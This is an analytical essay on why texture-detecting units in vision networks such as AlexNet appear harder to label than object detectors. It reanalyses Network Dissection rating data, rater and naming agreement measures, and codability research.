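# Why texture detectors are harder to label than object detectors in vision networks

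## Units, labels and how agreement is measured

A convolutional network is a program that learns from examples how to process images. It passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which applies a set of small learned filters to the previous layer's output. Researchers have long tried to label single filters with words for what they respond to, such as "red", "striped" or "dog". Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, asked people whether such labels fitted, and labels for texture detectors near the input got fewer votes than labels for object detectors. How much that result means depends on what the voters saw, where the labels came from, and which of several kinds of agreement the votes measure.

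### Units, receptive fields and top images

A unit is one channel of a layer, meaning one filter together with the grid of numbers it produces as it moves across the image. Each number is the unit's activation at one position. Much of the labelling work uses AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied a version whose first layer has 96 units, each with a 55-by-55 grid of activations, and whose fifth layer has 256 units, each with a 13-by-13 grid. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any function that turns an input into a single number, including a weighted sum of channels. The votes on texture and object detectors concern single channels.

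A unit's receptive field is the patch of the image that can affect its activation at a given position. The architecture limits its size. In AlexNet the limit is a square 19 pixels wide after the first layer and 195 pixels wide after the fifth. The region that noticeably affects the activation is smaller. Zhou and colleagues measured it in 2014 by sliding an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels over each of a unit's strongest images, three pixels at a time, which made about 5,000 altered copies per image. They recorded how much each alteration changed the activation, centred the resulting maps on the most active position and averaged them. In a network trained to recognise scenes, the measured width was about 18 pixels after the first layer and 72 after the fifth. People labelling a first-layer unit therefore see image patches with little room for a whole object.

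A listing by MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind much of this work, gives first-layer unit 66 of AlexNet the colour label "red" and first-layer unit 11 the texture label "veined". *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows a part detector that responds to bicycle wheels, in a network trained on objects, and an object detector that responds to table lamps, in a network trained on scenes. A unit's depth is only a rough guide to its type of label. The same MIT listing labels first-layer unit 58 "sky", which counts as an object, although a patch 18 pixels wide can show little of a sky beyond its colour.

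To see what a unit responds to, researchers run a large image collection through the network, record the unit's activations and keep the images that activate it most, called its top images. In 2014 Zhou and his co-workers used 200,000 images, about half scenes and half objects, and showed people 60 top images per unit. Later studies usually show 15, and highlight the active region or mask everything else.

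Top images come from the extreme end of a unit's range, which matters more for some units than for others. *Curve Detectors*, an article in the online journal Distill, describes units that respond to curves of a preferred orientation. These units are active at about 10 per cent of positions, and their activation falls gradually as the curve turns away from that orientation. A viewer who sees only the 15 strongest patches learns the preferred curve but not how activation falls off. *Feature Visualization* points out that a dataset also supplies examples from the whole range of activations, so researchers don't have to use only the strongest.

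### Where labels come from

The oldest method is to have people describe a unit in a phrase. In the 2014 study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, named the common theme of a unit's 60 top images in their own words. They then marked the images that did not fit and assigned their phrase to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to scenes. A unit's precision was the share of its images that fit the phrase, and around 60 per cent of the units in each layer scored above 75 per cent. For the 2017 votes, Zhou and colleagues used phrases that three people per unit had written independently, each with a confidence score. They labelled the unit with the most common phrase, or with the phrase that had the highest confidence score if the writers disagreed.

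An algorithm can instead pick the label from a fixed list of concepts, as Network Dissection does. This requires images in which people have already marked those concepts.

A third approach has a model write free text. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced a system called MILAN, which learned from about 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 units in seven networks, three per unit. MILAN contains one model of the probability p(d | E) that a person would write description d for a set of top image regions E, and another of the probability p(d) that a person would write d for any unit at all. It picks the description with the highest value of

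log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

Subtracting the second term penalises phrases that would fit almost anything. *DeViL* (2023) trains a different text-writing model on the same collection of human descriptions, so both systems inherit the describers' habits.

### Network Dissection step by step

Bau and colleagues treat each unit as if it were designed to outline one concept, and measure how well it does so.

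1. They pass every image x in Broden, a collection with marked regions for 1,197 concepts, through the network and store the activation map of each unit k, which is its grid of activations for that image.
2. For each unit they find the threshold T_k that only 0.5 per cent of its activations exceed, counted over all positions in all images: P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.
3. The activation map is coarser than the image, so they enlarge it to the resolution of the marked regions. They use bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of the neighbouring values, and they place each grid value at the centre of its receptive field.
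4. They keep the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T_k. These pixels form the unit's active region, M_k(x).
5. For every concept c they compare the active region with the marked region L_c(x) by intersection over union, the area the two share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over the dataset:

   IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The IoU sums for a concept c run only over images with at least one marked concept of the same category, so the score for a texture uses only images with texture labels. A unit counts as a detector for c if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit takes the top-ranked one as its label.

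Suppose the images contain a total of 200,000 pixels and each image has every kind of label needed. After thresholding, the unit's active region covers about 1,000 pixels.

| Concept | Marked pixels | Shared with the active region | Covered together | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 4,000 | 600 | 4,400 | 0.14 |
| curtain | 900 | 150 | 1,750 | 0.09 |
| blue | 30,000 | 900 | 30,100 | 0.03 |

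"Striped" and "curtain" both pass the cut-off, and the unit gets the label "striped". "Blue" covers nine tenths of the active region, more than either of the others, but fails because so much blue lies outside that region.

Because the threshold is relative, every unit gets an active region, however weak or incoherent its responses are, so only the score distinguishes units that match a concept from units that don't. The 0.04 cut-off is a convention. Bau and his co-workers report that other cut-offs change how many units count as detectors but leave the ordering of networks stable. In the MIT listing for AlexNet's first layer, 13 of the 96 units score above 0.04. A later version of the method, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), keeps the top 1 per cent of activations and scores 1,825 concepts. It replaces the marked regions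 with the output of a segmentation model, a program that outlines objects and materials automatically.

### Rater agreement, naming agreement and accuracy

In the 2017 votes, each rater saw 15 top images with highlighted patches and a phrase, and voted yes or no on whether the phrase described most of the patches. The raters did not know whether a person or the algorithm had supplied the phrase. Rater agreement is the share of yes votes. It depends on both the phrase and the set of images, so another phrase for the same unit could score higher.

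Naming agreement comes from a different task, in which several people describe the same thing without seeing each other's words. Suppose ten people name a picture and five of them write "sofa". The share who gave the most common name is 50 per cent whether the other five all write "couch" or write five different words. For this reason *Polish norms for a set of colored drawings of 168 objects* also reports the entropy

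H = Σ p_i log₂(1/p_i),

where p_i is the share of people who gave name i. H is 0 when everybody gives the same name, 1 in the "couch" case and about 2.2 in the case with five stray words. Another common measure is Simpson's index, which *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions* applies to faces:

Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1),

where n is the number of times people gave a particular response and N is the number of responses in all. It is the chance that two randomly chosen people gave the same answer, so here higher means more agreement: 0.44 with "couch", 0.22 with the stray words.

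Whole phrases almost never match word for word, so both measures are too strict for units. In MILAN's training data, three people described a fourth-layer AlexNet unit as "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". A third-layer unit was described as "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". Exact matching gives zero for both units, although the first three people plainly meant the same thing. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* therefore uses BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words and gives credit for near-synonyms. Average agreement between describers ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 across the seven networks. These figures allow comparisons between networks, but they don't distinguish different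 wordings of one idea from different ideas.

Low naming agreement also distorts any test that treats human descriptions as correct. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) reports that the three descriptions of a unit often don't match, and that the most generic label then scores best against them, because a vague phrase is closest to all three.

Rater agreement can be high even when naming agreement is low. For one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer, people wrote "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection chose "crosswalk". The labels share no words, but a rater looking at painted stripes on a road could reasonably accept either.

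Accuracy is a separate matter. Oikarinen and colleagues hold that a label should approximate the function from input to activation, so that a reader can tell which inputs activate the unit strongly and which do not. Votes on top images measure only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept. If a unit is active for two dogs and a cat but inactive for a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the labels "pet" and "animal" both have a recall of 1. They differ only in precision, the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit, which is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". Measuring precision requires images outside the top set.

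IoU counts both false positives and misses, so it measures accuracy, but only for concepts on the list and only when a unit's activation is reduced to active or inactive. A unit with a low IoU can still be a good detector. In a scene-recognition network, Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that unit 150 had an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes. They then used the unit's peak activation to distinguish airplanes from other objects in a separate image collection, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent.

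### Three meanings of "resists description"

The claim that texture units are hard to describe can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence. Levinson and Majid (2014) drew most of the necessary distinctions in *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, while studying why some senses, such as smell, seem harder to put into words than others.

The mildest reading, the no-word claim, is that no single word exists for what the unit responds to. Levinson and Majid discuss Yélî Dnye, a language with no word for blue, whose speakers have to say something like "similar to the shallow sea over sand". Similarly, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of units in vision networks that respond where fine detail on one side gives way to coarse detail on the other. English has no everyday word for this pattern, but a sentence can describe it. Such gaps are specific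 to one language at one time, and speakers can always coin a word.

The no-shared-phrase claim is that people who describe the unit independently do not converge, which naming agreement tests directly. People can have the vocabulary and still not converge, so Croijmans and Majid (2016), in *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*, treat dedicated vocabulary, length, consistency and correctness as separate measures of how well a language can describe something. In their experiment, wine experts described wines more consistently than novices did, but coffee experts were no more consistent than novices in describing coffee. One possible reason is that wine experts write and talk about their subject far more. If so, low agreement may reflect the describers' lack of practice as much as the thing they describe, and hardly anyone has practice in describing 18-pixel patches.

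The strongest reading is that no phrase of any length, no formula and no picture adequately describes what the unit responds to (the no-adequate-description claim). This resembles what Levinson and Majid call strong ineffability, which in its widest form covers every possible language, including logical and artificial ones. A failed search for a description is only weak evidence for the claim, since someone may find a better description later. A single description that predicts the unit's activations on new images refutes the claim for that unit. Psychologists ran a similar test on colour words by having one person describe a colour and another pick it out of an array.

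Each of these three claims can be true without the others. There may be no word for a unit that can still be described accurately, as with the frequency detectors. People may also agree on a wrong phrase, for instance if everyone writes "animal" for the pet unit. A low share of yes votes does not establish any of the three claims on its own, because it shows only that the raters judged one phrase a poor fit for one set of patches.

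## The ratings behind the claim

The claim that texture units are harder to label than object units rests on one experiment, in which Mechanical Turk workers judged labels for a single AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. When an algorithm chose the labels, the workers accepted clearly fewer for texture units than for object units. But when people wrote the labels, the difference was under three percentage points across the whole network, and it disappears when comparing units in the same layer. Bau and colleagues published the ratings by layer in the original conference paper on Network Dissection, and Zhou and colleagues later split them by type of unit in an extended version.

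### How a unit came to be rated

The human phrases come from the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues, which predates Network Dissection and looked for object detectors in scene-recognition networks. Workers wrote the phrases in their own words, because a fixed dictionary might have biased the answers or hidden interesting properties. To check that workers were taking care, the researchers included three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and a worker could submit an answer only after marking those three as not belonging.

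Only one of the three phrases written for each unit advanced to the next stage. Neither paper's description of the ratings reports how often the writers agreed. That figure, broken down by type of unit, would have measured how consistently the writers named textures, which the votes do not measure.

Raters then checked whether the chosen phrase was valid for the unit. Only units whose phrase they accepted counted as "interpretable" and stayed in the study. A second group of raters voted on the human phrases for these units, mixed at random with Network Dissection's labels. Every human phrase in the published ratings had therefore already passed one vote, unlike the automatic labels.

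Neither paper says how many people voted on each label, but the published percentages seem to be based on one verdict per label, from either a single voter or a majority. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of labels, such as 13 of 19 or 22 of 23, and these numbers add up to the published total for every layer. Averages over several voters would rarely produce whole numbers that do this. If each label did get a single verdict, the percentages don't show whether a rejected label lost narrowly or unanimously. Percentages for small groups are also sensitive to individual labels. In a group of 19 units, one label more or less changes the result by about five points.

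### Ratings by layer

Both papers call AlexNet's five convolutional layers conv1 to conv5, counting from the input.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a validated phrase | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Human labels accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Automatic labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

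Bau and colleagues took the 91 per cent in conv5 as a sign that people recognise and agree on objects and parts more readily than they do the shapes and textures of lower layers. The figures by layer support that only weakly. Human labels did as well in conv1 as in conv4, although nearly all the rated units in conv1 respond to colour or texture and about half of those in conv4 respond to objects. The score is lowest in conv2 and rises in conv5, but it does not increase steadily across the layers.

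Acceptance of automatic labels nearly doubles from conv1 to conv5, although it changes little between conv2 and conv4. Raters judged both human phrases and automatic labels for the same units. In conv1, they accepted the human phrase for 47 of the 57 units and the automatic label for 21. So at least 26 of those units had a human phrase that raters accepted but an automatic label that they did not.

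### Ratings by type of unit

The extended version sorts the rated units into six types. Zhou and colleagues conclude from this breakdown that people have no trouble labeling high-level units but find lower-level ones, especially textures, harder to label. They describe the automatic labels as also weaker for lower layers and for textures.

The paper gives no totals for the whole network, so the table below derives them from the published percentages. It converts each percentage into a number of accepted labels, adds these numbers across the five layers and divides the sum by the total number of units.

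| Type | Rated units | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 156 | 85% | 51% |
| Texture | 231 | 82% | 48% |
| Material | 21 | 86% | 76% |
| Part | 46 | 91% | 76% |
| Object | 374 | 84% | 65% |
| Scene | 54 | 70% | 59% |

With human labels, textures score less than three points below objects, with a margin of error of about six points either way. Colours score slightly above objects, and scenes, the highest-level type, score lowest. These results don't fit the idea that labelling gets harder as features get simpler. With automatic labels, textures score 17 points below objects, with a margin of about eight, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

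The rated texture units tend to be in earlier layers than the object units, which explains the small gap between the two types in the pooled figures for human labels, but not the large gap for automatic labels. About 31 per cent of the texture units are in conv1 and conv2, against 6 per cent of the object units. In conv5, where human labels did best overall, the shares are 10 and 30 per cent. If the texture units had been spread over the layers like the object units, and had kept their own score in each layer, raters would have accepted about 86 per cent of the human labels for textures, against 84 per cent for objects. For automatic labels, the same adjustment lowers the texture score from 48 to 46 per cent, against 65 per cent for objects.

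### Human labels within each layer

The percentages below are those published by Zhou and colleagues for human labels, with the number of rated units in brackets.

| Type | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92% (36) | 80% (45) | 82% (44) | 84% (19) | 100% (12) |
| Texture | 68% (19) | 81% (53) | 83% (64) | 81% (72) | 96% (23) |
| Material | none | 50% (2) | 100% (2) | 78% (9) | 100% (8) |
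| Part | none | none | 92% (13) | 94% (17) | 88% (16) |
| Object | 50% (2) | 68% (22) | 84% (109) | 83% (127) | 90% (114) |
| Scene | none | 25% (4) | 67% (15) | 71% (14) | 81% (21) |

Raters did not accept texture labels at a clearly lower rate than object labels in any layer. They accepted 96 per cent of texture labels and 90 per cent of object labels in conv5, and 81 per cent and 68 per cent in conv2. Objects were ahead by one point in conv3 and two in conv4. The texture lead in conv5 is weak evidence, because raters rejected only one texture label there and a second rejection would have lowered the figure to 91 per cent.

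The table's best evidence that people find some textures hard to label comes from conv1, where raters accepted 13 of the 19 human labels for texture units and 33 of the 36 for colour units. This evidence is weak. If unit type made no difference, the chance of a gap at least this unusual would be about one in twenty, according to Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small samples). Even that figure overstates the evidence, because it doesn't account for choosing this comparison after seeing the whole table. The gap is also between textures and colours, and conv1 has too few object units (only two) for these ratings to show whether object labels would have done better.

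The breakdown also shows that the dip in conv2 comes from the labels for objects and scenes. Raters accepted only 16 of the 26 human labels of that kind in the layer, or 62 per cent, compared with 79 of the 98 low-level labels for colours and textures, or 81 per cent.

Every type except parts scored at least as well in conv5 as in any earlier layer, so the larger share of objects in conv5 does not explain its rise either. If conv5 had contained the same mix of types as conv4, its human labels would have scored about 92 per cent, slightly more than they did. Larger patches may have made its units easier to label by giving raters more context, since the measured receptive field is about 72 pixels wide in conv5, compared with 60 in conv4 and 18 in conv1. The ratings do not show whether patch size or some other difference between the layers was responsible.

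In a sample of 55, people's phrases for the first layer's texture units were rated somewhat worse than their phrases for its colour units. The conclusion that textures are harder for people to label goes well beyond this result.

### Automatic labels within each layer

With Network Dissection's labels, the gap between textures and objects remains when we compare units within the same layer. The units are the same as in the previous table.

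| Type | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 44% | 53% | 55% | 42% | 67% |
| Texture | 26% | 58% | 42% | 54% | 39% |
| Material | none | 50% | 50% | 89% | 75% |
| Part | none | none | 85% | 71% | 75% |
| Object | 0% | 59% | 57% | 65% | 75% |
| Scene | none | 50% | 53% | 29% | 86% |

In conv2 the two types score about the same, at 58 and 59 per cent. Objects then lead by 15 points in conv3, 11 in conv4 and 36 in conv5. Only the labels for objects improve towards the output, so the gap is widest in conv5, the layer where people did best on textures.

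In conv5, raters accepted 22 of the 23 human labels for texture units but only 9 of the 23 automatic ones. For at least 13 of those units, then, a person could describe the top images to a rater's satisfaction but the algorithm's label failed. The automatic labels for these units can't have failed because there was nothing to describe. Bau and colleagues attribute the shortfall in conv1 to Broden's colour and texture concepts, which they found could match good descriptions for only a minority of units.

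The set-up makes the automatic labels look worse next to the human ones than they otherwise might, for two reasons. First, the human phrases had already passed the earlier screening. Even so, the second vote rejected 146 of those 882 phrases, about one in six, so probably no method could have scored near 100 per cent. Second, unless MIT's listing for AlexNet's first layer describes a different training run, raters must also have judged automatic labels that fall below the method's IoU cut-off. They accepted about 21 automatic labels in conv1, but only 13 units in the listing pass the cut-off.

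Neither feature explains why the automatic labels do worse for textures than for objects. That would require weak labels to be more common among texture units, and the papers don't report IoU scores by type for the rated units.

### Who decided which units were textures

All of these comparisons depend on which units count as texture units, and Zhou and colleagues do not say who decided. The workers in the 2014 study sorted their phrases into six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, and scenes. The ratings instead use the six categories of Broden, which separates materials from textures and has no group for regions and surfaces. Either somebody sorted the human phrases again, or each unit took the type of the label that Network Dissection gave it.

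Whether the human or the automatic label set a unit's type matters when the two describe different things. For one unit in conv4, the human label was "windows" and the automatic label was the texture "chequered". If the human label set the type, this is an object unit with a texture word as its automatic label. If the automatic label set the type, it is a texture unit, and a yes vote for "windows" counts as a success in labelling textures, although the word names an object. The high human scores for textures could then come partly from object words.

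It is unclear whether the ratings group units by the algorithm's labels or by the descriptions people wrote. They include two object units in conv1, where a patch is about 18 pixels wide, and four scene units in conv2, where it is about 37. A person looking at such patches would be unlikely to write the name of a scene, whereas the algorithm can pick any concept in Broden, as it did for the first-layer unit labelled "sky". But Zhou and colleagues introduce the counts as the number of units for each "type of description", which could equally refer to what people wrote.

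The case against their conclusion holds either way, but the ratings support a different finding in each case. If people's phrases set the types, texture phrases that passed the first check did as well in the second vote as object phrases. If the algorithm set the types, people found acceptable phrases about as often for units that best matched a texture as for units that best matched an object, and the ratings do not show what kind of words they used.

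### The units that dropped out

Of the 1,376 units in the five layers, 494 were excluded from the vote because raters had not accepted the human phrase for them. The share of units that remained was 59 per cent in conv1, 49 per cent in conv2, 64 per cent in conv3, 67 per cent in conv4 and 76 per cent in conv5. The published acceptance rates omit the excluded units, which makes the early layers look easier to label than they were.

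When the failures are included, the share of all units in a layer that had a phrase pass both votes is 49 per cent in conv1, 38 in conv2, 53 in conv3, 55 in conv4 and 69 in conv5. The gap between conv1 and conv5 grows from 9 points to 20. This is a better argument for a difference between early and late layers than the one in the paper, although conv2 still has a lower share than conv1.

The papers don't give types for the units that dropped out, so this does not settle anything about textures. Thirty-nine units in conv1 lacked a validated phrase. If none of them was a texture unit, people succeeded with 13 of 19 textures in that layer, as published. If all of them were, the figure is 13 of 58, or 22 per cent. For conv5, the figure could be anywhere from 26 to 96 per cent for textures and from 59 to 90 per cent for objects. Texture units may well have failed the first check more often than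 object units, in which case the similar success rates among the units that passed would be misleading. That would fit the heavier losses in early layers, where textures and colours are common, but those losses would also be expected if every type of unit were harder to describe in early layers.

In the 2014 study, by contrast, the share of units whose phrase fitted most of their top images was about the same in every layer, at around 60 per cent. The people describing the units therefore found a clear theme about as often in early layers as in late ones. They judged the fit of their own phrases, whereas in the later study other people did. Early layers might do worse in the later study because their phrases are harder for a stranger to apply, for instance when a writer has a particular arrangement of lines in mind and the phrase does not convey it. But the later study also chose one phrase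 out of three and asked a different question, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### One network, and an old one

The ratings cover only one trained copy of a 2012 architecture. That copy picked the correct scene out of 205 for half of its test images. The number and location of texture units depend heavily on the task a network is trained for. In the 2014 study, the same architecture had more units for simple elements and colours when trained on objects, and more units for objects and scenes when trained on scenes.

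Zhou and colleagues later used Network Dissection's labels to compare a wider range of networks. AlexNets trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving image puzzles, developed many texture detectors and few object detectors. One trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors. Training without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during learning, also produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Deeper networks such as ResNet-152 had a larger number of distinct detectors than AlexNet in their last convolutional layer.

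These comparisons count labels that passed the IoU cut-off. The votes suggest that this is an unreliable way to count textures in particular. In the last layer of the one network that people checked, raters rejected 14 of the 23 automatic labels for texture units.

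## The view that people share names for objects but not for textures

One explanation for why textures are harder to label than objects is that English speakers share names for objects but not for textures. If people see fifteen patches of dogs' faces, most will write "dog". If they see fifteen patches of fine crossing lines, they may write "grid", "mesh", "woven" or "chequered", and many will disagree with whichever label the researchers keep. On this view, a texture unit can respond as regularly as an object unit, but people lack a shared word for what it responds to. Research on naming confirms that people name some kinds of things far more consistently than others, but studies in which people described units in their own words support the explanation much less.

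### From vocabulary to votes

English has more words for objects than for textures. Bhushan, Rao and Lohse used 98 words in their 1997 study of English texture terms, and Cimpoi and colleagues chose 47 texture words in 2014, whereas English has many thousands of nouns for things. Objects also have an obvious level of detail for naming, which Rosch and colleagues called the basic level in 1976. People shown a picture of a kitchen chair tend to say "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". It is less obvious whether to call a surface "patterned", "striped" or "banded".

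A shortage of words isn't enough to cause disagreement, though. If English had only one word for all textures, everyone would use it, and naming agreement would be perfect even though the label would be almost uninformative. People disagree when several words fit about equally well and none is the usual choice. So the argument depends on whether texture words overlap in this way, as well as on how few there are.

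A rater who would have written "mesh" could still accept "grid". Disagreement about names therefore explains low votes only if raters tend to reject phrases they would not have chosen themselves.

### Codability

Psychologists call the ease with which speakers can name something its codability. Brown and Lenneberg studied it for colours in 1954. According to *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages* (Majid, Roberts and colleagues, 2018), several of their measures were correlated: how short people's answers were, how quickly they answered, whether they agreed with each other, and whether they repeated their answers later. Agreement between speakers was most strongly related to what the measures had in common. People were also better at recognising the more codable colours.

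Majid and her co-workers therefore measured codability as agreement. They used Simpson's index, the chance that two randomly chosen speakers gave the same name. In Quartz's *How well you can identify colors, sounds, and tastes*, Majid illustrates the idea with nine imaginary people naming a shade of green, who split either seven, one and one or three, three and three. The same splits can stand for an object unit and a texture unit. Suppose seven people write "dog", one "puppy" and one "animal" for the object unit, and three each write "grid", "mesh" and "woven" for the texture unit:

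object: (7 × 6 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0) / (9 × 8) = 42/72 = 0.58

texture: (3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2) / (9 × 8) = 18/72 = 0.25

The numbers are invented, but a difference of this kind is what the view predicts.

For the real study, fieldworkers asked 313 people in 20 languages, three of them sign languages, to name colour chips, geometric shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. They collected 44,091 descriptions. The researchers kept only the main element of each answer, so "light moss green" counted as "green". English speakers were consistent about colours, shapes and sounds, and much less so about textures, tastes and smells. The ranking varied by language. Malay speakers agreed most about shapes and least about smells, while speakers of Umpila, an Australian language, did the opposite.

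The English results can't show whether English speakers agree more on names for objects than on names for textures they see, because the study included no objects and no visual textures such as stripes or meshes. Speakers agreed well on names for colours and poorly on names for textures, but they explored those textures by touch, as rough or smooth surfaces.

Agreement also varies with what a community does. Average codability for shapes was 0.51 in communities that make patterned pottery and 0.20 in those that don't. For sounds it was 0.27 in communities with specialist musicians and 0.11 elsewhere. These are correlations across a small number of languages, and only a handful of the many cultural practices tested showed a link, so some of the links may be due to chance. If they are real, practice affects agreement, as it may for wine experts, and weavers might describe AlexNet's texture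 units more consistently than Mechanical Turk workers do.

### Colour units as a test

Colours and textures are both low-level features, but English speakers share common names for colours. If shared names make units easier to label, people's labels for colour units should be accepted more often than their labels for texture units. In AlexNet's first layer, 92 per cent of the colour labels were accepted, compared with 68 per cent of the texture labels. In the other four layers, the acceptance rates differed by at most four percentage points, and texture labels did slightly better in two of them. A general shortage of texture words should have lowered the acceptance rate for texture labels in every layer.

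A defender of the view could reply that people can describe a texture by naming something that has it, and a large patch often shows something recognisable they can name. Majid and colleagues note that English speakers usually describe smells in a similar way, by their source. A patch 18 pixels wide seldom contains anything recognisable, so the lack of texture names would matter only in the first layer.

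People do borrow names from objects when they describe units. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* includes a unit in ResNet-152 that three people described as "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes". Another description reads "areas that look like keys on a keyboard". Borrowing would explain why texture labels catch up with colour labels after the first layer. It also weakens the view as a general account, because people who can borrow a name from an object don't need a texture word.

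People share some colour names better than others. Ratnasingam, Piantadosi and colleagues analysed 110 languages in *Color naming across languages reflects color use* and found that people always communicate better about warm colours, the reds and yellows, than about blues and greens. If the view is right, labels for red units should get more votes than labels for blue ones. The published ratings combine all colours, so they can't test this prediction. People may also disagree on a label even when they use common words. For one second-layer AlexNet unit, they wrote "red objects", "bright red and yellow objects" and "bright glowing areas that include yellow".

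### Free descriptions of 20,000 units

MILANNOTATIONS, the set of human descriptions from which MILAN learned, can be used to check whether people agree on names, since three people described each unit independently. They were told to summarise everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence, and that the regions might show one thing or several. Writers took about 30 seconds and earned eight cents per unit. At that pace they had little reason to search for the right texture word, and a request to summarise everything encourages people to list the things in the pictures.

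The kinds of words people use change between layers. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted mainly by object, adjectives make up 24.3 per cent of the words for the first layer and 10.2 per cent for the fifth, while nouns rise from 37.5 to 46.0 per cent. In ResNet-152 trained on the same images, adjectives fall only from 11.8 to 8.6 per cent, with a peak in between. These figures fit the idea that early layers respond to qualities and later ones to things. They don't show whether people agreed on the words, because three people can agree on an adjective such as "red" as easily as on a noun such as "dog".

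The number of different words that people used bears more directly on the view. MILANNOTATIONS includes an AlexNet trained on scenes, like the one in the 2017 experiment, with 256 units in both its second and fifth layers. For the second layer people wrote about 3,700 words in all, using 297 different ones. For the fifth they wrote only about 3,100 words but used 486 different ones. The convolutional networks in the collection contain four more pairs of equally large layers, and in each pair the layer nearer the image drew fewer different words. (The one network of another type, a vision transformer, shows no clear trend.)

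The view is correct that people use a smaller vocabulary for low-level units. But a smaller vocabulary gives two people fewer ways to differ, so it could raise naming agreement as easily as lower it.

The published agreement scores are for whole networks, not individual layers, so they can't test the view directly. But a comparison between networks goes against it. The table lists the four image classifiers. The third column gives the average share of adjectives across a network's layers, weighted by the number of units in each layer, and the last column gives agreement between describers as a BERTScore.

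| Network and training images | Adjectives, first and last layer | Adjectives, average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, scenes | 26.8% and 17.6% | 22% | 0.27 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 24.3% and 10.2% | 15% | 0.25 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 11.8% and 8.6% | 10% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, scenes | 11.1% and 5.5% | 7% | 0.17 |

Agreement is highest where people used the most adjectives. The same pattern appears in the two versions of BigGAN, a network that generates images. Adjectives average 11 per cent and agreement 0.26 in the version trained on ImageNet, against 7 per cent and 0.24 in the version trained on scenes. If shared names for objects drove agreement, we would expect it to be higher where people used fewer adjectives. The comparison is crude, since the networks differ in many other ways. Frequent words such as "lines" or "objects" might also raise BERTScore even when the writers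 meant different things.

Three describers are hardly enough to measure agreement on a single unit, because Simpson's index can then take only three values: 1 if all three agree, 0.33 if two do, and 0 if nobody does. If we keep only the main element of each description, as Majid and colleagues did, the fourth-layer AlexNet unit that everybody described in terms of animal legs scores 1, and so does the plaid-shirt unit. The third-layer unit that one person described as whiskers and two as lines scores 0.33. A unit near the output of ResNet-152 scores 0, because people wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". These published examples are too few to show how common each case is, but they include a texture on which people agreed and a late-layer unit on which they did not.

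### One word for every unit

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* compared labels from three systems with human descriptions of 103 units in ResNet-152. It also tested a dummy system that labelled every unit "depictions". Averaged over the layers, the dummy beat all three systems on all three measures of text similarity. On two of the measures, "depictions" was closer to the human descriptions than they were to each other.

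The same experiment gives the breakdown by layer that the original agreement scores lack. ResNet-152 groups most of its layers into four large blocks, numbered from the input. The first three rows below show how similar the human descriptions of a unit were to one another. CLIP and MPNet are models that turn text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the score measures how close two vectors are in direction, with 1 meaning identical. The last two rows compare labels with the human descriptions.

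| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between describers, CLIP | 0.764 | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Between describers, MPNet | 0.112 | 0.117 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Between describers, BERTScore | 0.839 | 0.847 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| "Depictions", CLIP | 0.775 | 0.799 | 0.790 | 0.782 |
| Best labelling system, CLIP | 0.745 | 0.787 | 0.789 | 0.783 |

(The BERTScores are far above those in MILANNOTATIONS for the same network, so the two papers evidently use different scales.)

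On all three measures, describers agreed least in the first block, as the view predicts. This is the best evidence for the view in the free descriptions, but it is weak because the differences are small, the paper gives no margins of error, and there are only about 25 units per block if the 103 are evenly spread. The researchers also chose only units for which at least two of the three descriptions were similar, with a CLIP score above 0.81, which excludes the units on which nobody agreed. If the first block had more of those, the true gap is wider than the table shows. The share of units in each block that met the rule would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't report it.

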